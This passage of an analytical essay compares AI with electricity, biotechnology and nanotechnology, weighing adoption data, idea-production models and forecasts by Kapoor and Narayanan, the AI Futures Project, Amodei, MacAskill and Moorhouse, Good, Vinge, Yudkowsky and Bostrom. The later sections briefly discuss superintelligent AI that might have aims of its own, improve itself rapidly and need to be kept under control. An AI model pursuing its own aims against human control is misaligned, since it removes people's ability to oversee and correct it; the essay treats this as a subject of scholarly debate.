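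The study is weaker evidence against biotechnology and nanotechnology. CRISPR is a single technique for editing genes, and Goldfarb and colleagues included it as one of several technologies they expected to fail. The study also counted a job posting only if it named the skill. A posting for an engineer to design transistors a few nanometres wide would probably not have counted as nanotechnology, because chip companies use other words for that work.

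A low score in one year may not last, either. Machine learning had a research score of 0.86 in 2010, so the same study done then would have overlooked it. But job postings mentioning machine learning rose about twentyfold by 2019, while those mentioning nanotechnology fell slightly, from 1,143 to 1,081. Nanotechnology may still have contributed to industry in ways that these postings don't measure.

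### The objection that AI is a system

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that economists called AI a general-purpose technology too early and that the label may never fit. They accept that AI is improving and prompts invention elsewhere. Their main objection is that AI had many uses but was not widely used, a distinction that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar drew.

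They supported this with good figures. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of job postings in the US information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.5% or less in 12 of the 20 sectors. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. They also cited Bresnahan's view that AI had reached a very large scale in just one activity, online retail and marketing, and mostly at a few dominant companies.

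They add a test of uniqueness from a later paper by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, who say that a general-purpose technology should have no close substitute. AI usually has one. A firm can sort job applications with an AI program, older software or a member of staff, and it would survive if the AI program disappeared. The test seems too strict to separate AI from electricity, since the steam engine was a good substitute for the electric motor when factories first bought motors. Factories came to depend on motors after reorganising around them.

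Vannuccini and Prytkova call AI a *large technical system* rather than a general-purpose technology, meaning a network of parts that have to develop together. An AI product needs algorithms, chips, data and a well-defined problem, and a shortage of any of these can hold up the rest. A carmaker that wants self-driving vehicles, for example, needs both more accurate software and chips that drain the battery less. This description is useful, but it separates AI from electricity less than it might seem to, because the historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of large technical systems largely from the history of electric power networks.

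Their evidence on how widely AI is used predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and no longer describes AI well. They also expected delays to come mainly from suppliers, who had to gather data, hardware and skilled staff before they could sell anything. Since 2022, AI companies have made new products available to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. If AI is still slow to change the economy, the main cause must be something other than suppliers.

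### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with electricity and the internet in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call these technologies normal even though both transformed society. They think AI's effects depend on the people and organisations that have to put it to use, and they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, with superhuman intelligence and a will of its own.

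"AI as Normal Technology" describes present AI as a tool and predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with people and organisations mainly in control. It also recommends that people treat AI as a tool they can keep under control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

The prediction depends on distinguishing three things that people often confuse. AI *methods* are the underlying techniques and models, such as large language models. *Applications* are products built from them, and *adoption* is people and organisations starting to use those products. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides adoption into early use and later adaptation. In his example, a company uses a language model to build a code editor, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Eventually, people might come to expect software made just for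 them.

Speeding up the first step does not necessarily speed up the others. A laboratory can release a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it needs a reliable product, trained staff, new procedures and perhaps a regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods start to improve much faster.

Safety is one of the main things they say slow the adoption of AI. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated models are harder to test for every situation they might encounter. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in tests by its maker, Epic, but in hospitals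 it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes these passages at length to dispute them.

The argument has consequences for policy. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly to keep its lead in AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the restrictions widen that lead by a few months at most. A few months matter very little if both countries spend decades learning to use general AI after building it, though they would matter a great deal if the first country to build it immediately gained a decisive advantage.

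### What the two authors later clarified

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant or predictable. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that powerful technologies usually have social effects that nobody foresees. They said AI already had some, such as people becoming attached to chatbot companions. They also said "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title but would not have conveyed what they were arguing against.

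They also restated the thesis, saying that a long chain of causes lies between a rise in what AI can do and an effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Society therefore has many chances to intervene. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology for anyone who already thinks this way.

They conclude that an impressive new model is no reason to doubt the thesis and a disappointing one is no reason to believe it. This is consistent, but it means that most AI news cannot be evidence against the thesis, which has to be tested by how quickly AI changes what organisations do. They accept that the thesis could fail, and say that if it does, it will probably be wrong altogether rather than in some details. They think this more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, though they doubt that self-improvement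 would remove obstacles outside the systems.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs and growth but thought that AI's risks called for extraordinary government action. In May 2026 they replied that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. It had never depended on slow diffusion, because a criminal can do harm without retraining a workforce or reorganising a company. So even if their view is right, electrification may be a good precedent for AI's effect on wages but a poor one for its effect on crime.

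Another objection is to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades to something very like AGI, able to replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, but it is not obvious what they would move to next. This is a fair point about general AI. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people would increasingly be employed to control AI, which assumes that supervising such systems would keep a very large number of people busy.

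### The reply that AI is profoundly abnormal

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. In its 2025 reply to the essay, the group says its largest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years. It also disputes the essay's claim about diffusion, and this objection can be checked against present systems.

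The group argues that Kapoor and Narayanan looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A doctor can start using a chatbot during a lunch break, while a hospital needs months of meetings to buy a sepsis tool. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people used AI without going through their institutions, sometimes against company policy.

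The reply attributes this to AI's resemblance to a person. Older statistical models were useless to anyone who could not install and interpret them, but a lawyer can consult a language model much as she would a paralegal, without learning a new way to work. The group concludes that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, and that it spreads so fast because it is so general.

The two sides give very different figures for doctors' use of AI. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Most doctors in that survey used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The surveys measured different things, and neither figure shows how often AI changed what happened to a patient.

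The AI Futures Project has another argument, which does not depend on adoption by ordinary firms. In its scenario, the important users are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. An AI company can use its latest model the day it is ready, without needing a regulator's approval or having to persuade staff. If general AI first speeds up AI research, as the group expects, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would do little to delay it. Data on the whole economy cannot refute this argument, because a country's average adoption could be very slow while a few laboratories moved extremely fast.

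### How fast earlier technologies spread

Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners who first tried electricity often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. They gained little at first, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft.

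American factories took a generation to adopt electric motors. Economic historians such as Warren Devine and Paul David have found that these motors supplied about 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York. The share passed half around 1919 and reached more than three-quarters by 1929. Factory productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

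Some biotechnology has spread much faster. Soybeans genetically modified to survive weedkiller covered 17% of US soybean land in 1997, soon after they went on sale, 68% in 2001 and 94% by 2014, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Farmers could plant the new seed in the same fields with the same machinery, and it made weeds easier to control. Tractors, which were expensive and replaced horses that farmers already owned, had spread far more slowly. Only about 4% of American farms had one by 1920, according to Arena Magazine.

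The seeds did not spread everywhere, though. Farmers worldwide planted about 190 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2019, according to the industry-supported group ISAAA, which was roughly an eighth of the world's cropland. Most European farmers grew none, because of regulation and public opposition. A technology can take over a market within a decade in one country and remain almost absent from another for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

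Industrial robots are closer to the electric motor. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961. In 2017, more than half a century later, 1.3% of American firms were using or testing robotics, according to the survey that Vannuccini and Prytkova used. That figure makes robots look rarer than they are, because a corner shop and a car factory each count as one firm. Only 5.5% of firms in the same survey were using or testing touchscreens or kiosks for customers, though these are familiar technologies. The world's factories had 162 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2023, and South Korea's had 1,012, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Robots are common in a few industries and countries and much less common elsewhere.

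### How fast AI is spreading

People have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, arguing that the early growth came from curious people trying a famous product and that the number of users only doubled in the following year. That is a good reason to distrust the chart, but the slower year was a poor guide to later growth. By the time they wrote, in September 2025, the number of users had again grown several times over.

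Their better point is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give everyone access to a new capability overnight, but people may make little use of it. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most did so rarely, and AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project quotes this finding from the original essay and replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since advice from a single session can change a national policy.

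Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals, and changes in the Census Bureau's survey questions make the trend hard to track. Starting in 2023, the Bureau asked firms in its regular business survey whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from just under 4% to about 10% in two years. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, including work such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new question. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026.

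The Census figure of 22% is not directly comparable with the figures for electric motors. It counts a firm that used a chatbot once in a fortnight the same as one that rebuilt its business around AI, whereas the motor figures measure how much of the power in factories was electric. The share of working hours spent using AI is a fairer match, and in 2024 it was somewhat below the 5% that motors had reached in 1899. AI got that far within two years of ChatGPT's release, while motors took nearly two decades. On this rough comparison AI had the faster start, but that does not show how long the reorganisation will take.

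Large companies show the same gap between use and results. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their earnings before interest and tax, no higher than the year before. These are managers' own estimates, and AI's effect on earnings is hard to isolate. Still, if using more AI quickly raised profits, a year of rapid expansion should have increased that share.

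### Why the numbers support both sides

The rapid personal adoption of AI supports the AI Futures Project's view because it shows that a general system people can talk to avoids much of the expense and training that held back earlier machines. The earnings figure supports Kapoor and Narayanan, who expected firms to gain little until they changed how they work. Both sides can accept all of these numbers, but they disagree about which ones will matter later.

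Comparing genetically modified soybeans with electric motors suggests a way to test whether AI is like electricity. The soybeans spread quickly because farmers could fit them into their existing work, while electric motors brought large gains slowly because factories could not do the same. A doctor can fit today's AI into existing work by using it to check a treatment plan. Handing part of the doctor's job to AI is more like adopting electric motors, because the hospital has to settle who checks the work, who sees the records and who is liable for mistakes.

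General AI might avoid this problem if it could take over an existing job the way a new employee does, learning the firm's habits and asking colleagues when unsure. The firm could then benefit from it without reorganising first. Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" and expect every use to need careful evaluation. New employees also need supervision at first, but firms already know how to provide it.

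Electricity is a doubtful precedent here, because a general AI could presumably help to redesign the organisation adopting it. A motor could not draw up a new floor plan for the factory, and managers and engineers took decades to work out good ones. But a general AI could not grant itself a licence, make a union agree to new working practices or give customers a reason to trust it. If obstacles like these are the main cause of delay, its adoption might still look much like electrification. If the main cause is that few people know how to reorganise the work, adoption could be much faster. The 2026 figures don't show which is the case, because the firms they cover are using systems that fall short of general AI.

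## The view that AI is a new method of invention

Some economists count AI among a small group of technologies that change how people invent things, and they expect it to speed up research in biotechnology, nanotechnology and many other fields. Electricity was different. Inventors designed washing machines because of it, but it did little to help them with the designs. The economists' view is a middle position that treats AI as more than another general-purpose technology, but still relies on ordinary economics and on precedents that go back to corn breeding.

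This view has a weaker form, in which AI is a very good research tool, and a stronger form, in which AI does the researcher's job. People often shift between the two.

### Hybrid corn

The standard example of a new method of invention is hybrid corn, and it comes from the economist Zvi Griliches. American farmers traditionally let their corn pollinate freely and kept some of the seed to plant. Breeders of hybrid corn instead inbred several lines until each was uniform, then crossed unrelated lines to get more vigorous plants. By 1918 D. F. Jones had developed the double cross, a cross between two such hybrids, which made the seed cheap enough to sell. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than the older corn.

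Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, mainly wanted to explain why some parts of the country took up the new seed years before others. Part of the reason was that each hybrid suits a growing season of a particular length, so breeders had to develop different ones for different regions. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a new method of innovating". Economists now usually call such a technique a method of invention.

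The method still left breeders with much work to do. Good hybrids reached the midwestern Corn Belt in the early 1930s but did not begin to appear in the South until the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the regions where they expected the largest profits, and southern research stations had produced few useful hybrids before the mid-1940s. A method of invention makes later inventions cheaper, but somebody still has to pay for each one and do the work. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, saw much the same process in the Green Revolution, when breeders developed modern crop varieties for poorer countries.

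### Deep learning as a research tool

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) applied Griliches's idea to deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. One of its examples is Atomwise, a company that trained a network to predict which molecules would have a useful biological effect, so that chemists can use the predictions to decide what to test. Atomwise was also using the technique to look for pesticides, much as breeders could take hybridisation to another region or crop. No drug found this way had reached the market when the paper was written.

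Cockburn and colleagues ask two questions about a technology: whether it changes how people invent, and whether it is useful in many fields. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for medical research, changed how scientists study disease but is no use in aerospace engineering. A factory robot built for one task meets neither criterion. Robots that respond to their surroundings, such as self-driving vehicles, might become a general-purpose technology, but they mostly don't help anyone invent. Cockburn and colleagues think deep learning could meet both criteria, as only a handful of technologies have. Optical lenses are an earlier example. They were useful in spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they let scientists study things nobody had been able to see.

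To test their argument, they collected 95,840 papers on AI from 1990 to 2015 and sorted them by keyword. About 61% were on learning systems, 22% on robotics and 12% on symbolic systems, an older kind of AI that reasons by applying rules to symbols. After 2009, the number of papers on learning systems outside computer science more than doubled in seven years, reaching nearly half of all AI papers. The table gives the number of papers in four fields close to biotechnology and nanotechnology for 2004–2006 and 2013–2015.

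| Field | Learning systems | Robotics | Symbolic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 258 → 600 | 33 → 65 | 93 → 105 |
| Medicine | 231 → 516 | 69 → 83 | 96 → 84 |
| Chemistry | 325 → 490 | 24 → 92 | 139 → 149 |
| Materials science | 209 → 429 | 36 → 225 | 32 → 101 |

Learning systems had by far the most papers in all four fields. But robotics grew faster in chemistry and materials science, from a low base, which is some evidence against the claim that robotics does little for research. The evidence may be weak, since a paper about better materials for robots would presumably also count as a robotics paper.

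The patents support the argument less. Of 13,615 American AI patents granted from 1990 to 2014, about 41% were for robotics, 29% for symbolic systems and 28% for learning systems. Robotics was still ahead at the end of the period, although patents on learning systems had begun to rise faster and patents take years to appear. These shares also depend on what counts as an AI patent. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents and got totals from 67,187 to 595,047. Only 1.36% of the patents found by at least one method were found by all four.

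Even perfect counts could show only that scientists in many fields use learning systems, not that those scientists discover things any faster. Cockburn and colleagues claimed direct support only for the idea that deep learning is a general-purpose technology, and thought it was probably far too early to trace its effects on invention elsewhere.

Acharya, Shao and Xu find that firms that adopt AI spend more on research and development and become more productive, with no significant change in their operating costs. They estimate that these firms raise productivity across the economy by about 1.5% in a typical year after adoption. We would expect these results if AI helped firms invent rather than just save money. But a good research tool could have an effect of that size, so we can learn little from it about whether AI could replace researchers.

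### The idea-production equation

Economists who study long-run growth often describe research with an equation:

new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and A is the existing stock of ideas. θ (theta) is how productive research is for a given R and A, so a better microscope raises θ.

The two exponents allow for diminishing returns. λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1, so doubling the number of researchers gives fewer than twice as many ideas, because some of them duplicate each other's work. φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. They can help, as calculus helped physicists, but people also tend to find the easy ideas first. If φ is less than 1, a field needs more and more research to keep its stock of ideas growing at the same percentage rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*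 (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a model of this type and calls the duplication of work "stepping on toes" and the depletion of easy ideas "fishing out".

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 10,000 ideas, with θ = 0.1 and both exponents equal to 0.5. Raising a number to the power of 0.5 means taking its square root, so the field produces 0.1 × 10 × 100 = 100 new ideas a year, which increases its stock of ideas by 1%.

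Now suppose a new instrument doubles θ. The field then produces 200 ideas a year and grows by 2%. But by the time it has 40,000 ideas, the same 100 researchers produce 0.2 × 10 × 200 = 400 a year, which is only 1% growth. Fishing out has brought growth back down to its original rate, and the field needs another such instrument to return to 2%.

Suppose instead that θ stays at 0.1 and a company adds 9,900 AI systems, each as good as a human researcher. R is now 10,000, and the field produces 0.1 × 100 × 100 = 1,000 ideas a year. A hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as many ideas. But if the company can keep adding systems, it can make up for the fishing out. For example, when the field has 40,000 ideas, 40,000 researchers will keep it growing at 10%.

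### Why supplying researchers is the larger claim

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most technologies are at best a one-off multiplier on what researchers can do. The multiplier can be very large. They note that AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which in some ways matches millions of years of laboratory work. But biologists still have to decide which proteins to study and what to do with the structures, and AlphaFold does not increase the number of biologists.

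MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by only about 4% a year. But if an AI system could do a researcher's whole job, people could make more researchers by copying it, without the twenty-year education that Gubrud mentioned.

The stronger claim requires AI to do a scientist's whole job, which is a demanding condition. If a system did 90% of the job instantly and free of charge, but left 10% that only a person could do, each scientist could get through at most ten times as much work. The system would be an excellent tool, but the number of people would still limit research until AI could do the last 10% too. That claim is therefore about general AI, or something close to it, and evidence that today's scientists find AI useful doesn't establish it.

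Manufactured researchers might also contribute less than the same number of people. Copies of one model could produce similar ideas and make the same mistakes, so they might duplicate each other's work more than human scientists do, which would lower λ. Their owners could reduce this problem by training them differently, but nobody knows by how much.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicts that biology and medicine would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

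Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to direct experiments through people or laboratory robots. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is by far the stronger claim. He complains that biologists keep picturing AI as a way to analyse data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does.

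He argues that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of it. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier, and many do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once.

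CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years or so to turn it into a tool for editing genes. The example is weaker than it looks, because some of that delay was a wait for data. In 2005 researchers realised that CRISPR might be an immune system because they found stretches of viral DNA in it, which they could recognise only because other scientists had by then sequenced enough viruses. Cleverer biologists might still have shortened the delay, but probably not by the full 25 years.

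Amodei allows for such delays. He doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and cells and animals take time to grow. He also expects later improvements that AI makes to AI to matter less than one might think, because intelligence has diminishing returns. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei doesn't explain why AI would stay only slightly more capable than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Both expect AI to keep improving, but Amodei thinks that beyond some point an even smarter biologist would still spend much of the time waiting for the same experiments.

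His forecast is based more on judgement than calculation, and he runs a company that sells AI. He says that everything in the forecast could easily be wrong. It clearly applies a mature form of AI to today's biology.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast more broadly that AI is fairly likely to match the total research effort of humans within two decades. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability was falling about 10-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year.

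Using their version of the idea-production equation, they calculate that making a century of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer train larger models and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, making it about ten million times as large after a decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

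Returns to research diminish severely in this model. A 600-fold increase in research gives 100 years of progress, while a ten-million-fold increase, about 17,000 times larger, gives just over 300. The forecast is therefore less fragile than its enormous numbers make it seem, because much slower growth in AI would still be enough for the first 100 years of progress.

The forecast is weaker where research depends on experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs equipment and physical work, and they allow for this by raising the required growth in research effort tenfold, to about 10,000-fold. That works only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, by choosing better ones or replacing them with simulations. If it can't, no increase in research effort would be enough. In their *Introduction* to the book that contains Cockburn and colleagues' chapter, Agrawal,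 Gans and Goldfarb describe a growth model in which tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the economy even after AI has automated the production of ideas.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could produce the century of progress they forecast even if medicine did not advance. That may save their forecast, but it weakens the claim that AI would speed up biotechnology and nanotechnology in particular. They also expect nanotechnology to arrive late in the process. Amodei's narrower forecast is riskier here, because it would be wrong if medicine did not advance.

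### Biotechnology's own methods of invention

Biologists can object that their field has been inventing methods of invention for fifty years. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) traces modern biotechnology from recombinant DNA through PCR, which copies a chosen piece of DNA many times, to rapid sequencing and CRISPR. These tools helped to produce one another. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Introducing the Emerging biotechnology atlas*, seeing DNA led to reading it, then to writing it, and then to editing it.

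Some of them also brought repeated improvements. Sequencing the first human genome cost roughly $3 billion, and the cost has since fallen by seven orders of magnitude, according to a paper by OpenAI. In the equation, sequencing is a tool that raised θ many times. Amodei's own argument depends on such tools, and he quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's view that scientific progress comes from new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order".

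The usual reply is that each of these tools serves one field or one step of research. Oettl's conference slides, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), divide research into choosing a question, having an idea, working out a design and testing it. For a new drug, this means picking a disease target, thinking of a mechanism, finding a suitable molecule among about 10^60 possibilities, and running clinical trials that take more than ten years. PCR and CRISPR help biologists with parts of this work, but neither would help an engineer design a bridge. Microscopes are useful in many more fields, from medicine to chip-making, but mainly for observing things.

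The reply is partly right, but it also applies to some of the best-known AI tools. AlphaFold works on proteins, and Atomwise's network mostly helps find the molecule. Computers are an even harder case, because scientists in every field use them for almost every step of their research. Cockburn and colleagues name digital computing as an earlier technology that both changed research and spread very widely. Digital computing, which AI runs on, is therefore at least one close precedent for AI as a research tool.

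General AI would differ from a computer because it would not need a scientist to tell it what to work on. It would therefore add to the supply of researchers, but that supply has grown before. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that research effort in the United States had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, yet economic growth had not sped up, because new ideas had become harder to find at about the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a rise in research effort of at least 600-fold in ten years. Ideas would have to become harder to find far faster than they did over those eighty years to cancel the gains from such a rise.

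## The view that general AI is different in kind

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat general AI as a very large increase in something the economy already has, research effort. Earlier writers expected a more basic change. People have designed every technology so far and decided what to use it for. If a machine could think better than people, it could do the designing itself, and it might have aims of its own. Nearly all of these writers were discussing superintelligence, so some of their claims may not hold for an AI that is only as capable as a person.

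### The last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever need to make.

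Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. He added the easily overlooked condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he wrongly predicted that somebody would probably do it before the end of the twentieth century. The missed date doesn't refute his argument, which is only about what would follow if the machine existed, but he clearly misjudged how hard the first one would be to build.

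The argument also has a gap, because Good compared his machine with any one person, while thousands of engineers at many companies design a modern computer. A machine could be better than each of them and still worse than all of them together. Good's defenders can reply that people would run many copies of the machine, which is plausible but assumes that the copies would be cheap enough to run. The argument also leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last one.

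In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned Good's argument into a claim about historical precedent. He noted that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which has to try out each change in the real world. People can imagine what would happen before they act, and he thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster than ours would open a period as different from human history as people are from other animals. He called this change the Singularity and said that people would have to discard their existing models of the world when it came.

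However, Vinge was writing about superhuman minds in general, and AI was only one of his four routes to them. The other three were that large computer networks might become intelligent together with their users, people might become closely linked to computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He thought enhancing people with computers would probably be easier than building an AI from nothing, because people already have the parts that are hardest to develop. If biologists could produce superhuman minds, biotechnology would be different in kind for the same reason as AI.

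The biological route also has problems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not design the brain to be modified, and that even a small change in its chemistry can cause serious illness. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the 747 would be easier. As of October 2026, nobody has used biotechnology to raise a person's intelligence beyond the normal human range, so this route is as hypothetical as the assembler.

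Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), so his forecast has about four years left. He also said that one sign the Singularity was not coming would be that computer hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer cope with its complexity. Clock speeds did more or less stop rising around then, but engineers kept fitting more processors on a chip, so the sign never clearly appeared.

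### Yudkowsky on the power of intelligence

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, credits Vinge with observing that a future with smarter-than-human minds is different in kind. He thinks people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them picture a brilliant professor. Professors are not especially rich or powerful, so a machine with a very high IQ doesn't seem very important to them.

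Yudkowsky wants readers to compare people with other animals instead. People invented guns and money, and mice have neither, so he rejects the claim that intelligence is no match for them. Charm and political skill also come from the brain, so he counts them as part of intelligence, though the professor may lack them. Early humans had feeble teeth and claws, but they defeated lions and wolves by inventing weapons. He argues that on a scale from an amoeba to a human, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits inside a small dot.

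For this reason he says AI doesn't belong on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy. Human intelligence produced the progress in all three, so greater intelligence could make every line on the graph steeper. He adds that an AI might start doing its own engineering, which a skyscraper never does, however tall it is.

Computers have already sped up progress in medicine and manufacturing, so influence on other fields would not by itself make AI different in kind. The remark about skyscrapers gives a better reason, because even the most useful computers have needed people to decide what the next ones should be like.

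The comparison with animals is less convincing than it first appears, because it does not separate intelligence from accumulated culture. People with brains much like ours lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years. Reaching the Moon also took writing, universities, heavy industry and about 400,000 workers on the Apollo programme. Human intelligence was necessary for all this, but it took a very long time to have the effect that Yudkowsky describes. He could fairly answer that an AI would start with everything people have written down. But it would then be less like the first humans among the lions and more like a very able immigrant to a rich country, with much to gain from the people and industries already there.

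### Bostrom's eight features

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom lists eight unusual features of superintelligence under the heading "Superintelligence is different". He concludes that people should be wary of predicting its arrival by extrapolating from earlier technological breakthroughs. The fair comparison for superintelligence is with mature molecular assemblers and with engineered organisms more capable than today's.

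The argument begins with Good's claim that superintelligence may be the last invention people need to make. Biotechnology and nanotechnology would not remove the need for human inventors. A bacterium that makes insulin does not invent other drugs. A molecular assembler might be the last factory anyone needed, but someone would still have to invent the things it made.

The next feature Bostrom lists is that superintelligence would speed up progress in every other field. Assemblers would do some of this too, because a laboratory could have a new instrument within hours of designing it. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing, whose applications he says include very powerful computers, advanced weapons, interstellar probes and an end to ageing. So people with assemblers but no superintelligence might reach many of the same results, though they would have to work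 out the designs themselves.

Superintelligence would also lead to better superintelligence, he argues, because it could build better hardware and rewrite its own program. An assembler could build an improved design but could not work one out. Bacteria improve through mutation and natural selection, without understanding what they are improving. Both technologies therefore have part of this capacity for self-improvement, although neither can improve itself on purpose.

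Being easy to copy does little to distinguish AI from the other technologies. In good conditions the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes, so one cell could have a billion descendants in ten hours if the food lasted. The bacterium builds its copies from sugar and salts, while somebody has to supply another computer for a copied program. Bostrom says that another copy of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware, but that distinguishes AI only from people.

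Bostrom thinks superintelligence may also arrive suddenly. He expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be much easier than the step from the technology of 2003 to human-level AI, so it might take days rather than years. He gives no measurements to support this. Other technologies can also cause sudden change. Assemblers could produce Gubrud's one-day arms build-up, and a new virus can spread round the world in weeks. But those changes come from similar things rapidly increasing in number, while Bostrom describes a system rapidly becoming more capable.

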